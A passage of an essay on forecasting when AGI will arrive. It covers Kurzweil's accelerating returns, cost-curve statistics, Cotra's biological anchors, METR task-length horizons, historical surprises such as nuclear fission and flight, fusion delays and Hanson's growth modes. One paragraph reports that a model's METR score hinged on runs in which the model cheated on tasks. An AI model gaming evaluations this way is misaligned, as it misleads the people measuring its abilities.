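Kurzweil uses the law of accelerating returns to explain why the curve should continue. People build each generation of technology with the tools of the previous one, so better tools help them make still better tools faster. People also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more useful, which speeds up progress further.

Under the law, each technology follows an S-curve, with slow early progress, then a rapid rise, then a flattening as it nears its limits. Kurzweil claims that a new method takes over when the old one flattens, so progress across the whole sequence remains exponential. He counted five such methods in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

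The mathematical version is short. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers.

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = aW.
2. Knowledge grows in proportion to computing power: dW/dt = bV.
3. Together these give dW/dt = abW, which is exponential growth.

If spending on computing also grows exponentially, multiplying the second equation by it makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially. Kurzweil saw this double exponential in a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 and every two years from 1950 to 1966, and was doubling about every year by 2001.

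The argument depends mostly on the second equation, which assumes that each extra unit of computing power adds as much knowledge as the last one did, no matter how many of the easy improvements engineers have already made. If new ideas get harder to find, growth slows. The equations don't show whether ideas do get harder to find, so the case for the law depends on the historical chart.

The acceleration did not continue over the next two decades. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a leading graphics card of 2022, performs about 80 trillion standard calculations per second and cost $1,600 at launch. That is roughly 50 trillion per $1,000, or 14 doublings since 2000, one every 19 months. The 50 trillion is about half of what Moravec's 1998 estimate required and 1/400 of what Kurzweil's did. Counting the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use would narrow Kurzweil's gap several-fold but not close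 it. Instructions and calculations are not quite the same unit, but measured against his own estimate, Moravec's forecast of brain-scale hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s was close to right.

Part of the slowdown came from a change in how chips improve. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power, and Kurzweil counted on both the number of transistors and their speed doubling every two years. Then transistors became so small that leaking current and heat made higher speeds impractical. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium processor in 2004, and the top speed of ordinary processors has less than doubled since. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip, which helps only with work that programmers can split into parts that run at the same time.

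Moravec had read warnings about heat in 1996 but discounted them, because engineers had issued similar warnings in the mid-1970s and then solved the problems. The pessimists of the 1990s underestimated how many transistors would fit on a chip but were largely right about how fast each would run. Neural networks happen to suit highly parallel chips very well, because their arithmetic splits easily into parts that can run at the same time. Someone extrapolating from a 1990s chart could not have known that the trend that continued would be the one that mattered for AI.

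### Cost curves as a reference class

Forecasters can check whether trends like this usually continue, because many other technologies have cost records. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies by using earlier data to predict later data. The two most accurate formulas performed almost equally well. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The other was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles.

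The two formulas are hard to tell apart because production often grows exponentially too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when one formula's cost forecast is too high, the other's usually is as well, by a similar amount. Checking one against the other therefore gives a forecaster little protection against error.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They began with 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They modelled each as a random walk with drift:

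log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology. The shocks have a typical size K and they accumulate, so a bad year shifts the whole future path instead of being a temporary departure from a fixed line. A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of K², is then

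(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the second bracket comes from future shocks. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend, which grows with each year of the forecast and shrinks with more data. The first fraction corrects for estimating K as well, and it is close to 1 unless m is small.

For example, transistor costs fell by about 39% a year, with a typical shock of 0.24 on the logarithmic scale. A forecast 20 years ahead based on 37 yearly changes has a typical error of a factor of about four. Because transistor costs fell fourfold roughly every three years, the forecast date for reaching a given cost is off by about three years. With only five yearly changes, the typical error is a factor of 30, or nearly seven years. Real errors are somewhat larger than the formula implies, because shocks in consecutive years tend to go in the same direction.

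These results give good statistical support to the hardware half of the brain argument. A long, steady record of falling costs is a good guide to future costs, and a forecaster who distrusts every exponential curve will do badly. But technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53, was also the most erratic.

The class also suffers from selection bias. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen, which is reasonable when studying improvement but uses information a forecaster would not have had at the start. Nuclear and solar power both came into use in the late 1950s. By 2013 the price of a solar module had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times as expensive. Thirty years of falling costs are good evidence about year 31, but the 53 technologies that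 remained provide little evidence about whether a new technology will improve at all.

All of this applies to things that people can already make and sell. AGI has no price history, and forecasters can use an accurate forecast of computing costs to predict when AGI will arrive only if they also know how much computing it requires.

### Hardware is not capability

In 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a supercomputer that cost about $5 million and did 10 trillion calculations per second. It met Moravec's 1988 requirement years earlier than he predicted and at half the price. By 2008 the world's fastest supercomputer was ten times as powerful as the brain, according to his higher 1998 estimate. Scientists used such machines for simulations, and nobody knew how to make one think.

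In 2020, Ajeya Cotra produced a more careful form of the argument, called biological anchors, for Open Philanthropy. She asked how much computation it would take to *train* an AI system that could transform the world, and took a weighted average of several guesses, based on quantities such as the brain's computing power and all the computation done by animal nervous systems over evolution. She then projected spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms to see when developers could afford it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a reliable graph. With enough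 knowledge, he argued, people could build a mind that uses less computation than a brain, so forecasters cannot date AGI from the brain's computing power. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant.

Events since 2020 have fit the anchors better than this objection would suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that AI has improved mainly through more computation, as Cotra assumed, and that no new method has yet overturned the approach. Moravec had noticed an early form of the same pattern. When ordinary computers ran 10 million instructions per second, programs for reading printed text relied on rules that people wrote. At 100 million, programs that learned from examples replaced them. He expected learning to matter more as computers became more powerful.

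Cotra's median now looks too late, mainly because she underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. She expected "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The amount of computation alone grew 3.6-fold, and better algorithms contributed a further factor of 3.0, compared with the roughly 1.3 she had expected. She had based her estimate of 1.3 mostly on one study of image recognition, rounded it down, and acknowledged that it was the part she had researched least.

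In Cotra's model, the growth rate mattered more to the forecast date than the strange anchors that critics focused much of their effort on. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap the model had to cross at about twelve factors of ten, which takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and under 12 at 10.7-fold. A thousandfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one. When the analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of the model, its AGI date moved to 2030.

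So the reply to "hardware is not capability" is a good one for the period since about 2012, when researchers had a method that turned more computation into more ability. It does not support the earlier forecasts, because extra computing power improved AI much less in the decades before that. Even since 2012, better algorithms account for nearly half of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. Yudkowsky was right that knowledge matters as much as machines, but he was too pessimistic about whether anyone could measure progress in that knowledge.

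### Measuring the length of tasks

Forecasters can also extrapolate from what AI systems do, without comparing them to the brain. The most widely used measure for this comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. An AI system's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. When AI agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours.

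To get the figure, METR has software engineers and other specialists attempt a set of computing tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. METR fits a curve to the results for each model:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

Here α reflects the model's ability and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human completion time, at which the log-odds of success are zero. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under three hours to about twelve hours.

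METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and gave these doubling times:

| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in August that horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. The trend has therefore sped up, although how much depends on which tasks METR includes.

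The doubling time is less uncertain than the horizons. Many of the estimates of how long tasks take people come from only a few attempts, and some are guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for that uncertainty and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, that factor equals about five months of progress.

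In 2026 the best models began to exceed what the test could reliably measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The difference is over four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

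METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. It says that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, with a doubling time of four months.

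### From task length to AGI

Turning this trend into an AGI date takes the same steps as the brain calculation, with task length in place of calculations per second. Someone has to choose a horizon that would amount to AGI and then assume a doubling time. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the arithmetic gives:

| Horizon required | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
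|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | early 2027 | autumn 2027 | mid-2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | late 2027 | late 2028 | mid-2030 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | spring 2029 | late 2030 | spring 2033 |

The whole table spans about six years, even though its longest task is nearly 500 times as long as its shortest. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reached a similar answer: it estimated growth at about tenfold a year, gave a median of three years to AGI, and predicted that the pace would slow. The narrow range is convincing only if software tasks are a good guide to other tasks and the curve keeps its shape.

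METR finds that an exponential fits the past data much better than a straight line, and sees no sign yet of the flattening expected from an S-curve. This is weaker evidence of continued exponential growth than it seems, because the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, points out that tiny differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of where an S-curve levels off.

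The same proportional increase in task length can be much harder for AI at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The paper does not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. But a model could progress from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks with a small gain in ability, so doublings in that range are a poor guide to the effort that later ones will take.

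Progress might also speed up, because AI systems now help to build their successors. This is the feedback loop in Kurzweil's law, and people can now try to measure it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a METR investigation of the AI company Anthropic. METR found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether they will compound depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, a question Kurzweil assumed away in his second equation.

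The larger assumption is that the trend covers all cognitive work. METR's tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, with clear instructions and results that can be scored automatically. The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelancers, who are much slower than experienced employees. A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may also perform unevenly across tasks of that length. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

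METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If AI's horizon in some essential kind of work is a thousandth of its horizon in software, and both double at the same pace, the weaker skill is about ten doublings behind. That adds between two and a half and five and a half years to every date in the table. Even with that delay, a forecaster could expect AGI in the 2030s.

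The forecast would fail if there is work in which horizons are not doubling at anything like that rate. AI companies have made their fastest gains by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is harder to do where success is vague or takes years to show. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a job that requires judgement about what is worth measuring. Its staff considered none of the results useful. That is one task in one year, and models may soon improve at it, but there is not yet a trend for such work that could be used to forecast a date.

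## Flight, fission and fusion: famous surprises and famous delays

When people have no trend to extend, they often turn to stories about earlier inventions. The aeroplane and the nuclear reactor both arrived soon after experts had dismissed them or placed them decades away. Writers on AI risk cite them as warnings against confidence that AGI is far off, while sceptics cite fusion power, which physicists have been working towards since the 1950s.

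The philosopher Toby Ord recounts three famous surprises in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, called the hope of atomic energy "moonshine", but by the next morning Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", but less than four years later he was running one. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said people would not fly for 50 years, but he and his brother flew in 1903.

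Ord concludes that an eminent scientist's denial is a reason to doubt that a technology is coming, but that experts' record is too poor for anyone to bet their life on it. Yudkowsky, who had used the same cases in a 2017 essay, goes further. He argues that "decades away" mostly means that the speaker can't see how to do the thing, and that this feels the same two years before the breakthrough as fifty years before. He adds that people outside the leading project know even less. He therefore predicts that there will be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no sign that everyone recognises, until AGI is running. Neither infers from these cases that AGI is near.

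Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, largely agreed with both conclusions but thought the cases were weaker evidence than they looked. Readers defended the cases in the comments.

### Rutherford and the traffic light

Rutherford was discussing experiments in which John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at atoms. A proton that split a nucleus could release much more energy than it had carried, but so few did that the experiments always used far more energy than they produced. Backreaction's *Moonshine in Rutherford's brain* (2011) explains that he was right about that method, which was about as promising as making antimatter in a particle accelerator to fuel an engine. He was wrong to apply the same judgment to anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms.

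Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled reading about the speech in a London newspaper and thinking it over as he walked. As he crossed Southampton Row, it occurred to him that some element might release two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Two neutrons would then become four, then eight, and eighty such doublings would produce about as many neutrons as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

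The claim that Szilard had the idea of a neutron chain reaction by the next morning is doubtful. The American Nuclear Society's *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction* (2013) dates the idea to 12 September, the day *The Times* reported the speech. Jardine's *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb* (2013) points out that Szilard gave two versions of the story, and finds early October more plausible.

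A few weeks' difference matters less than the fact that Szilard did not know which element would work. He suspected beryllium, partly because physicists had published a wrong value for the mass of helium. Few colleagues were interested. In 1934 he applied for a patent, which he later assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw it because he could not make the process work. That same month, chemists in Berlin found that uranium nuclei split when they absorb neutrons. The first reactor ran on 2 December 1942, nine years after Szilard had the idea at the traffic light. For more than half of that time, even he, its strongest believer, had not found a workable material.

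One of Aird's two objections to using this case against experts is that Rutherford's dismissal provoked Szilard into looking for a way round it, so the timing was less of a coincidence than it sounds. A commenter replied that this strengthens the case against experts, since an expert whose denial helps to bring about the discovery is an especially bad guide. Aird mostly conceded. Anyone who had relied on Rutherford would have been misled, whatever Szilard's motive.

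The other objection is that Rutherford may not have meant what he said. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford foresaw an atomic weapon and played down the prospect in public to delay it. Ord answers that authorities' public statements would still have been untrustworthy. Aird replies that this would be a reason to distrust experts who have a motive to hide their views, but little evidence of how well experts forecast when they are candid.

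### Fermi's ten per cent

News of fission reached American physicists in January 1939. Szilard realised that the fragments of a split uranium nucleus would have excess neutrons, and he wanted to keep the subject secret from Germany. He asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to speak to Fermi, whose first response was "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, which he put at 10% when Rabi asked what "remote" meant. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

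Aird argues that this may not have been a failed forecast. Events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten, so judging Fermi would require a fair sample of his other forecasts. Some commenters accepted that the 10% figure changes the story. One of them objected that if experts say "remote" when they mean 10%, the public still can't learn from them whether a technology is close. The commenter added that a forecaster who gave a 10% chance to something that happened four years later evidently lacked most of the information needed to predict it.

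*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the 2025 AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, judges Fermi more harshly. It questions whether he had a physical argument for "Nuts!" and concludes that even a great expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change. That reasoning relies heavily on knowing the outcome. Szilard's earlier hopes for beryllium and indium had both failed, and someone who had dismissed them in the same way would now look wise.

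An outcome should count against a forecaster in proportion to how unlikely they said it was. Compared with someone who had given even odds, Fermi, who said 10%, should lose credibility by a factor of 5, and someone who had said 0.1% should lose it by a factor of 500. Fermi's estimate was at worst a mild error, but describing the chance as "remote" was a serious one, because most people would take that word to mean far less than 10%.

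Szilard and Walter Zinn answered the question on 3 March 1939, when they detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi soon detected them too in his own experiment. From then on, the researchers could track the average number of new fissions each fission causes. A chain reaction sustains itself once this number exceeds 1. Fermi's group measured about 0.87 in the autumn of 1941 and had passed 1 by the following summer.

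Hardly anyone outside the project knew, which supports Yudkowsky's claim about outsiders. Even Harry Truman learned of the bomb only when he became president. Aird objected that wartime secrecy makes this an unusual case, and that Soviet leaders, for example, knew about both the American and the German programmes. AI research in 2020 was far more open. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on a study of technological surprises for the research group AI Impacts, replied that what matters is how open it will be when the most important advances come, and he expected it to be closed by then. Outsiders can extrapolate a trend in AI only while companies let them test recent systems.

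### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The Wright story comes from a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which Wilbur recalled telling Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. Aird suggests that Wilbur may have invented the remark to make the achievement more impressive, misremembered it, or said it in frustration without really believing it. A commenter complained that these are speculations, and nothing shows that any of them is true. Even if the story is accurate, a gloomy comment to a brother is weak evidence about the forecasts that experts publish after some thought.

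Yudkowsky also cites a popular list of famous people who declared flight impossible. Aird checked the first and last quotations on it. The first had a source, but he found only other pages repeating the last.

Collections of this kind leave out the people who expected too much, and only the forecasts that were too late are famous. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of January 1908, Wright recalled that three aviators had predicted two years earlier that France would surpass the brothers' flights within three months, which it had not done. He also stood by his own forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. In July 1909, Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel, staying in the air for nearly as long as the Wrights had on their best flight of 1905. Wilbur could have argued that the French had not succeeded independently, since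 they had learned something from the Wrights' work, but he had clearly underestimated his rivals. The letter therefore contains one forecast that was too early and another that was probably too late.

### Kokotajlo's floor

Aird's more general objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky probably chose these stories because they illustrate the point. Suppose historians could find 1,000 occasions on which an expert called a technology impossible or distant. There would be ten mistakes to choose from if the experts were right 99% of the time, and 990 if they were right 1% of the time. A writer could find four good examples in either case, so the examples are almost no evidence of how often experts are right.

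One reader thought this too forgiving, because people can always find some reason why a failed prediction was not a serious one. Kokotajlo replied more precisely that even hand-picked examples are informative if they come from a small enough set. If only 100 technologies in history were as important as flight and nuclear weapons, and those two took almost the whole world by surprise, the chance that the next important one will do so is at least 2%, and higher if any of the other 98 were surprises too.

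This answers the complaint about selection well, but the 2% is easy to misread. It is the chance that AGI will surprise nearly everyone when it comes, not the chance that it will come in the next ten or hundred years. The figure depends on the length of the list. Kokotajlo thought that flight and nuclear weapons might both be in the top 20, which would raise the floor to 10%, while a list of 1,000 technologies would lower it to 0.2%. Any such list also leaves out technologies that never arrived.

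### ZETA and the wait for fusion

Cockcroft, whose proton experiments Rutherford had been discussing in 1933, later ran Britain's nuclear research. In 1957 his laboratory at Harwell switched on ZETA, a doughnut-shaped machine for fusing nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An electric current squeezed the gas and heated it to about five million degrees Celsius. That August the machine began to emit large numbers of neutrons, as it would if deuterium were fusing.

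According to *Sixty years ago* (2018), a history by the international fusion project ITER, 400 journalists came to the press conference on 24 January 1958. Cockcroft began cautiously, but when reporters pressed him he said he was "90 percent certain" the neutrons came from fusion. The next day's papers promised "a Sun of our own" and fuel for millions of years. The American physicist Lyman Spitzer had already pointed out that the results did not fit the theory. Less than four months later, Harwell issued a correction. Instabilities in the gas had produced the neutrons, and the deuterium had not been hot enough for fusion to produce so many.

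In 1958, Time magazine reported Cockcroft's forecast that fusion power would take at least ten years and might take as long as 50, with "twenty plus" as the most reasonable guess. This was more careful than the promise of fusion power in 20 years that people often associate with ZETA. Reporters also learned that a useful reactor would need temperatures above 100 million degrees, some 20 times what ZETA had reached. Even Cockcroft's upper limit of 50 years passed in 2008 without fusion power.

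Fission was the obvious comparison at the time, and it would have been a worse guide than Cockcroft's forecast. Britain opened a nuclear power station that supplied the public grid in 1956, 11 years after the first atomic bomb. The first hydrogen bomb exploded in 1952, so the same interval would have put fusion power in 1963. Much of the physics was the same, and many physicists worked on both technologies. But a fission reactor works at ordinary temperatures once enough of the right material is arranged correctly, while a fusion reactor has to confine extremely hot gas, which kept escaping in new ways.

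As of 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. In 2022 an American laser facility got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers delivered to it, but powering the lasers took about a hundred times as much energy as the pellet released. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, is due to start using its full fuel mixture in 2039, under a schedule proposed in 2024.

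Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, offers a version of the old joke from 60 years in the field: when the research was 10 years old the reactor was 10 years away, when it was 20 years old the reactor was 20 years away, and so on. This is the forecast that Laplace's rule of succession gives to someone who knows only the programme's age. After n years without success, the rule puts the chance of no success in the next t years at

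(n + 1) ÷ (n + t + 1)

which falls to one half when t = n + 1. On Turchi's account, the insiders' detailed knowledge gave them no advantage over a forecaster with a calendar.

In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?*, Shutaro Takeda, who works at Kyoto University and for a fusion company, describes a 2023 review of 45 publications. Over two decades, scientists' estimates of the wait for fusion fell from 28.3 years to 17.8 years. Because the wait shortened by only about ten and a half years in that time, the expected arrival date slipped from about 2031 to about 2041.

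Cockcroft and Fermi were both leading physicists who gave probabilities for claims about nuclear energy, 90% and 10% respectively, and in both cases the less likely outcome happened. Fermi's forecast became a parable about experts who doubt too much. Cockcroft's could equally be used to warn against experts' overconfidence, but one forecast from each man isn't enough to establish either lesson.

### Ten successes from how many attempts?

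Discussing ZETA alongside the Wright brothers gives a fairer account, but it doesn't produce a base rate. A writer who picks one success and one failure gets a 50% success rate only because of that choice.

Suppose that a historian lists ten ambitious goals that researchers reached within a generation, and every case is genuine. The list reads exactly the same in both of these worlds:

| | 20 goals attempted | 200 goals attempted |
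|---|---|---|
| Reached within a generation | 10 | 10 |
| Not reached | 10 | 190 |
| Base rate | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that five goals drawn at random include no success | 1.6% | 77% |

The historian could tell which world is real by drawing a small random sample from the full record. A sample of five goals with no successes is almost 50 times as likely in the world with 200 attempts.

A full record of past technological goals is hard to get because people forget the ones that failed. It has to come from documents written before anyone knew the outcomes, such as old research proposals. Fusion is unusual among late technologies in being famous, because governments kept paying for it. Hundreds of other projects closed after six years and were forgotten.

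### Searching for sudden jumps

Measuring past trends reduces reliance on anecdotes. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology for sudden jumps. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, minus the years that had actually passed. For example, if a machine's output had been rising by 2 units a year and went from 600 to 800 in five years with a new model, that would be 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. Jumps counted as "large" if they were at least 100 years and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the break to be unmistakable.

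| Trend | Event | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive energy per unit of weight | First nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 years |
| Speed of a message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 years |
| Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | First non-stop flight, 1919 | 351 years |
| Aircraft speed records, 1903 to 1976 | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 19 years |
| Errors in image recognition | AlexNet, 2012 | under 10 years |
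| Strength of chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | None | under 10 years |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events produced large and robust jumps. Such jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends (32%). Averaged over the years the data cover, they occurred about once per trend per thousand years.

AI Impacts describes the 32% as a loose upper bound, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often technologies jump. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers were deliberately looking for jumps. They collected around 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, then studied the ones for which they could find data. The resulting sample is less selected than four stories about experts who were wrong, but it is still heavily selected.

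The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth rate had itself been rising. The measure matters too. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

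*A prior for technological discontinuities* used a less biased sample: 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. It counts 12 with a big jump (24%) and guesses that about four (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. These are one person's judgements, based mostly on the Wikipedia entries. According to a commenter, AI Impacts had confirmed large, robust jumps in three of the eight technologies that both projects examined. Sudden jumps therefore seem uncommon but not extremely rare. Both samples consist mainly of technologies that exist, so they provide little evidence about how often a goal like fusion remains unachieved.

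A jump ahead of the trend is also different from an early arrival. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, an overnight leap from five-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a 40-year career would put AI about five years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' method would not count this as even a moderate jump, which has to be at least ten years ahead. A technology that is already improving very fast can reach a distant goal soon without breaking its trend, so the rarity of jumps in slower fields is not evidence that it won't.

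### Wide forecasts and early ones

What the famous surprises do justify is a wider forecast. Suppose that two people in 2026 both give AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050, a wait of 24 years. One thinks there are about two chances in three that the true wait is within a factor of 1.5 of that, and the other, impressed by Fermi and ZETA, allows a factor of 3. If both spread their probability in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they get:

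| | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle two thirds of the probability | 2042 to 2062 | 2034 to 2098 |
| AGI by 2031 | under 0.01% | 8% |
| AGI after 2100 | 0.3% | 15% |

The wider forecast assigns much more probability to arrival in the next five years, a possibility Ord and Yudkowsky wanted their readers to take more seriously. It also assigns almost twice as much probability to a wait beyond 2100 as to arrival by 2031, and the median date is unchanged.

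This evidence counts against confident predictions that AGI will or will not arrive soon. To justify Bouchard's figure of significantly less than 0.1% for AGI before 2033, a forecaster would need to know which obstacles remain and roughly how long each will take to overcome. A confident prediction of AGI by 2033 would require the same knowledge. Szilard did not know this about his own invention in December 1938, when researchers in Berlin were already making the missing discovery. Cockcroft's team at Harwell also lacked this knowledge about fusion, even with the largest fusion machine in the world.

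## Farming, industry and electricity: economic history as the comparison

Single inventions make a small and uneven sample, so some forecasters compare AGI with changes in the whole economy. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow more than a hundred times faster, which suggests that the next great change could be sudden and enormous. Electricity suggests a much slower change, since American factories gained little from it until about 40 years after the first power stations opened.

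### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson divides history into "growth modes", long eras in which the world economy doubled at a roughly steady pace. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fitted three such modes to estimates of world output over two million years. The figures below come from his May 2000 revision.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
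|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

Hanson calculated a speed-up for foraging by comparing its growth with that of the largest animal brains, which had doubled about every 34 million years. He conceded that brain growth is not obviously economic growth.

If the next mode speeds up growth as much as farming or industry did, its doubling time is the industrial one divided by a past speed-up:

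- 6.3 years ÷ 246 = 1.3 weeks
- 6.3 years ÷ 144 = 2.3 weeks

An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year. Hanson called such results "fantastic", but pointed out that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have sounded just as fantastic to people living before them.

The world economy has never doubled in as little as 6.3 years. In 2000 it was doubling about every 15 years, which Hanson attributed to industry still gradually taking over from the older mode. He also tried a simpler model that added up four modes, with an extra one between farming and industry. It fitted the data almost as well, but its past speed-ups ranged from 4-fold to about 270-fold, which put the next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years. The abstract of Hanson's later version says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

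Hanson estimated the date of the next transition by assuming that each growth mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he counted nine doublings for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, which would make the next transition overdue. Animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and using that number gave him a date around 2075. Other ways of counting in the original paper gave dates from 1963 to 2162.

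Hanson's dates also depended on which theory he started from. In June 1998, he wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that a faster mode of growth might come within about 50 years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published the same month, he used a theory of investment and got roughly a century and a half.

Hanson tested the method on the past, using only data up to 1900. The four-mode model predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The three-mode model, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

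The preferred model has fit the years since 2000 less well. It implies that by 2020 the economy should have been doubling about every 12.5 years, but output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Growth slowed when the model predicted it would speed up.

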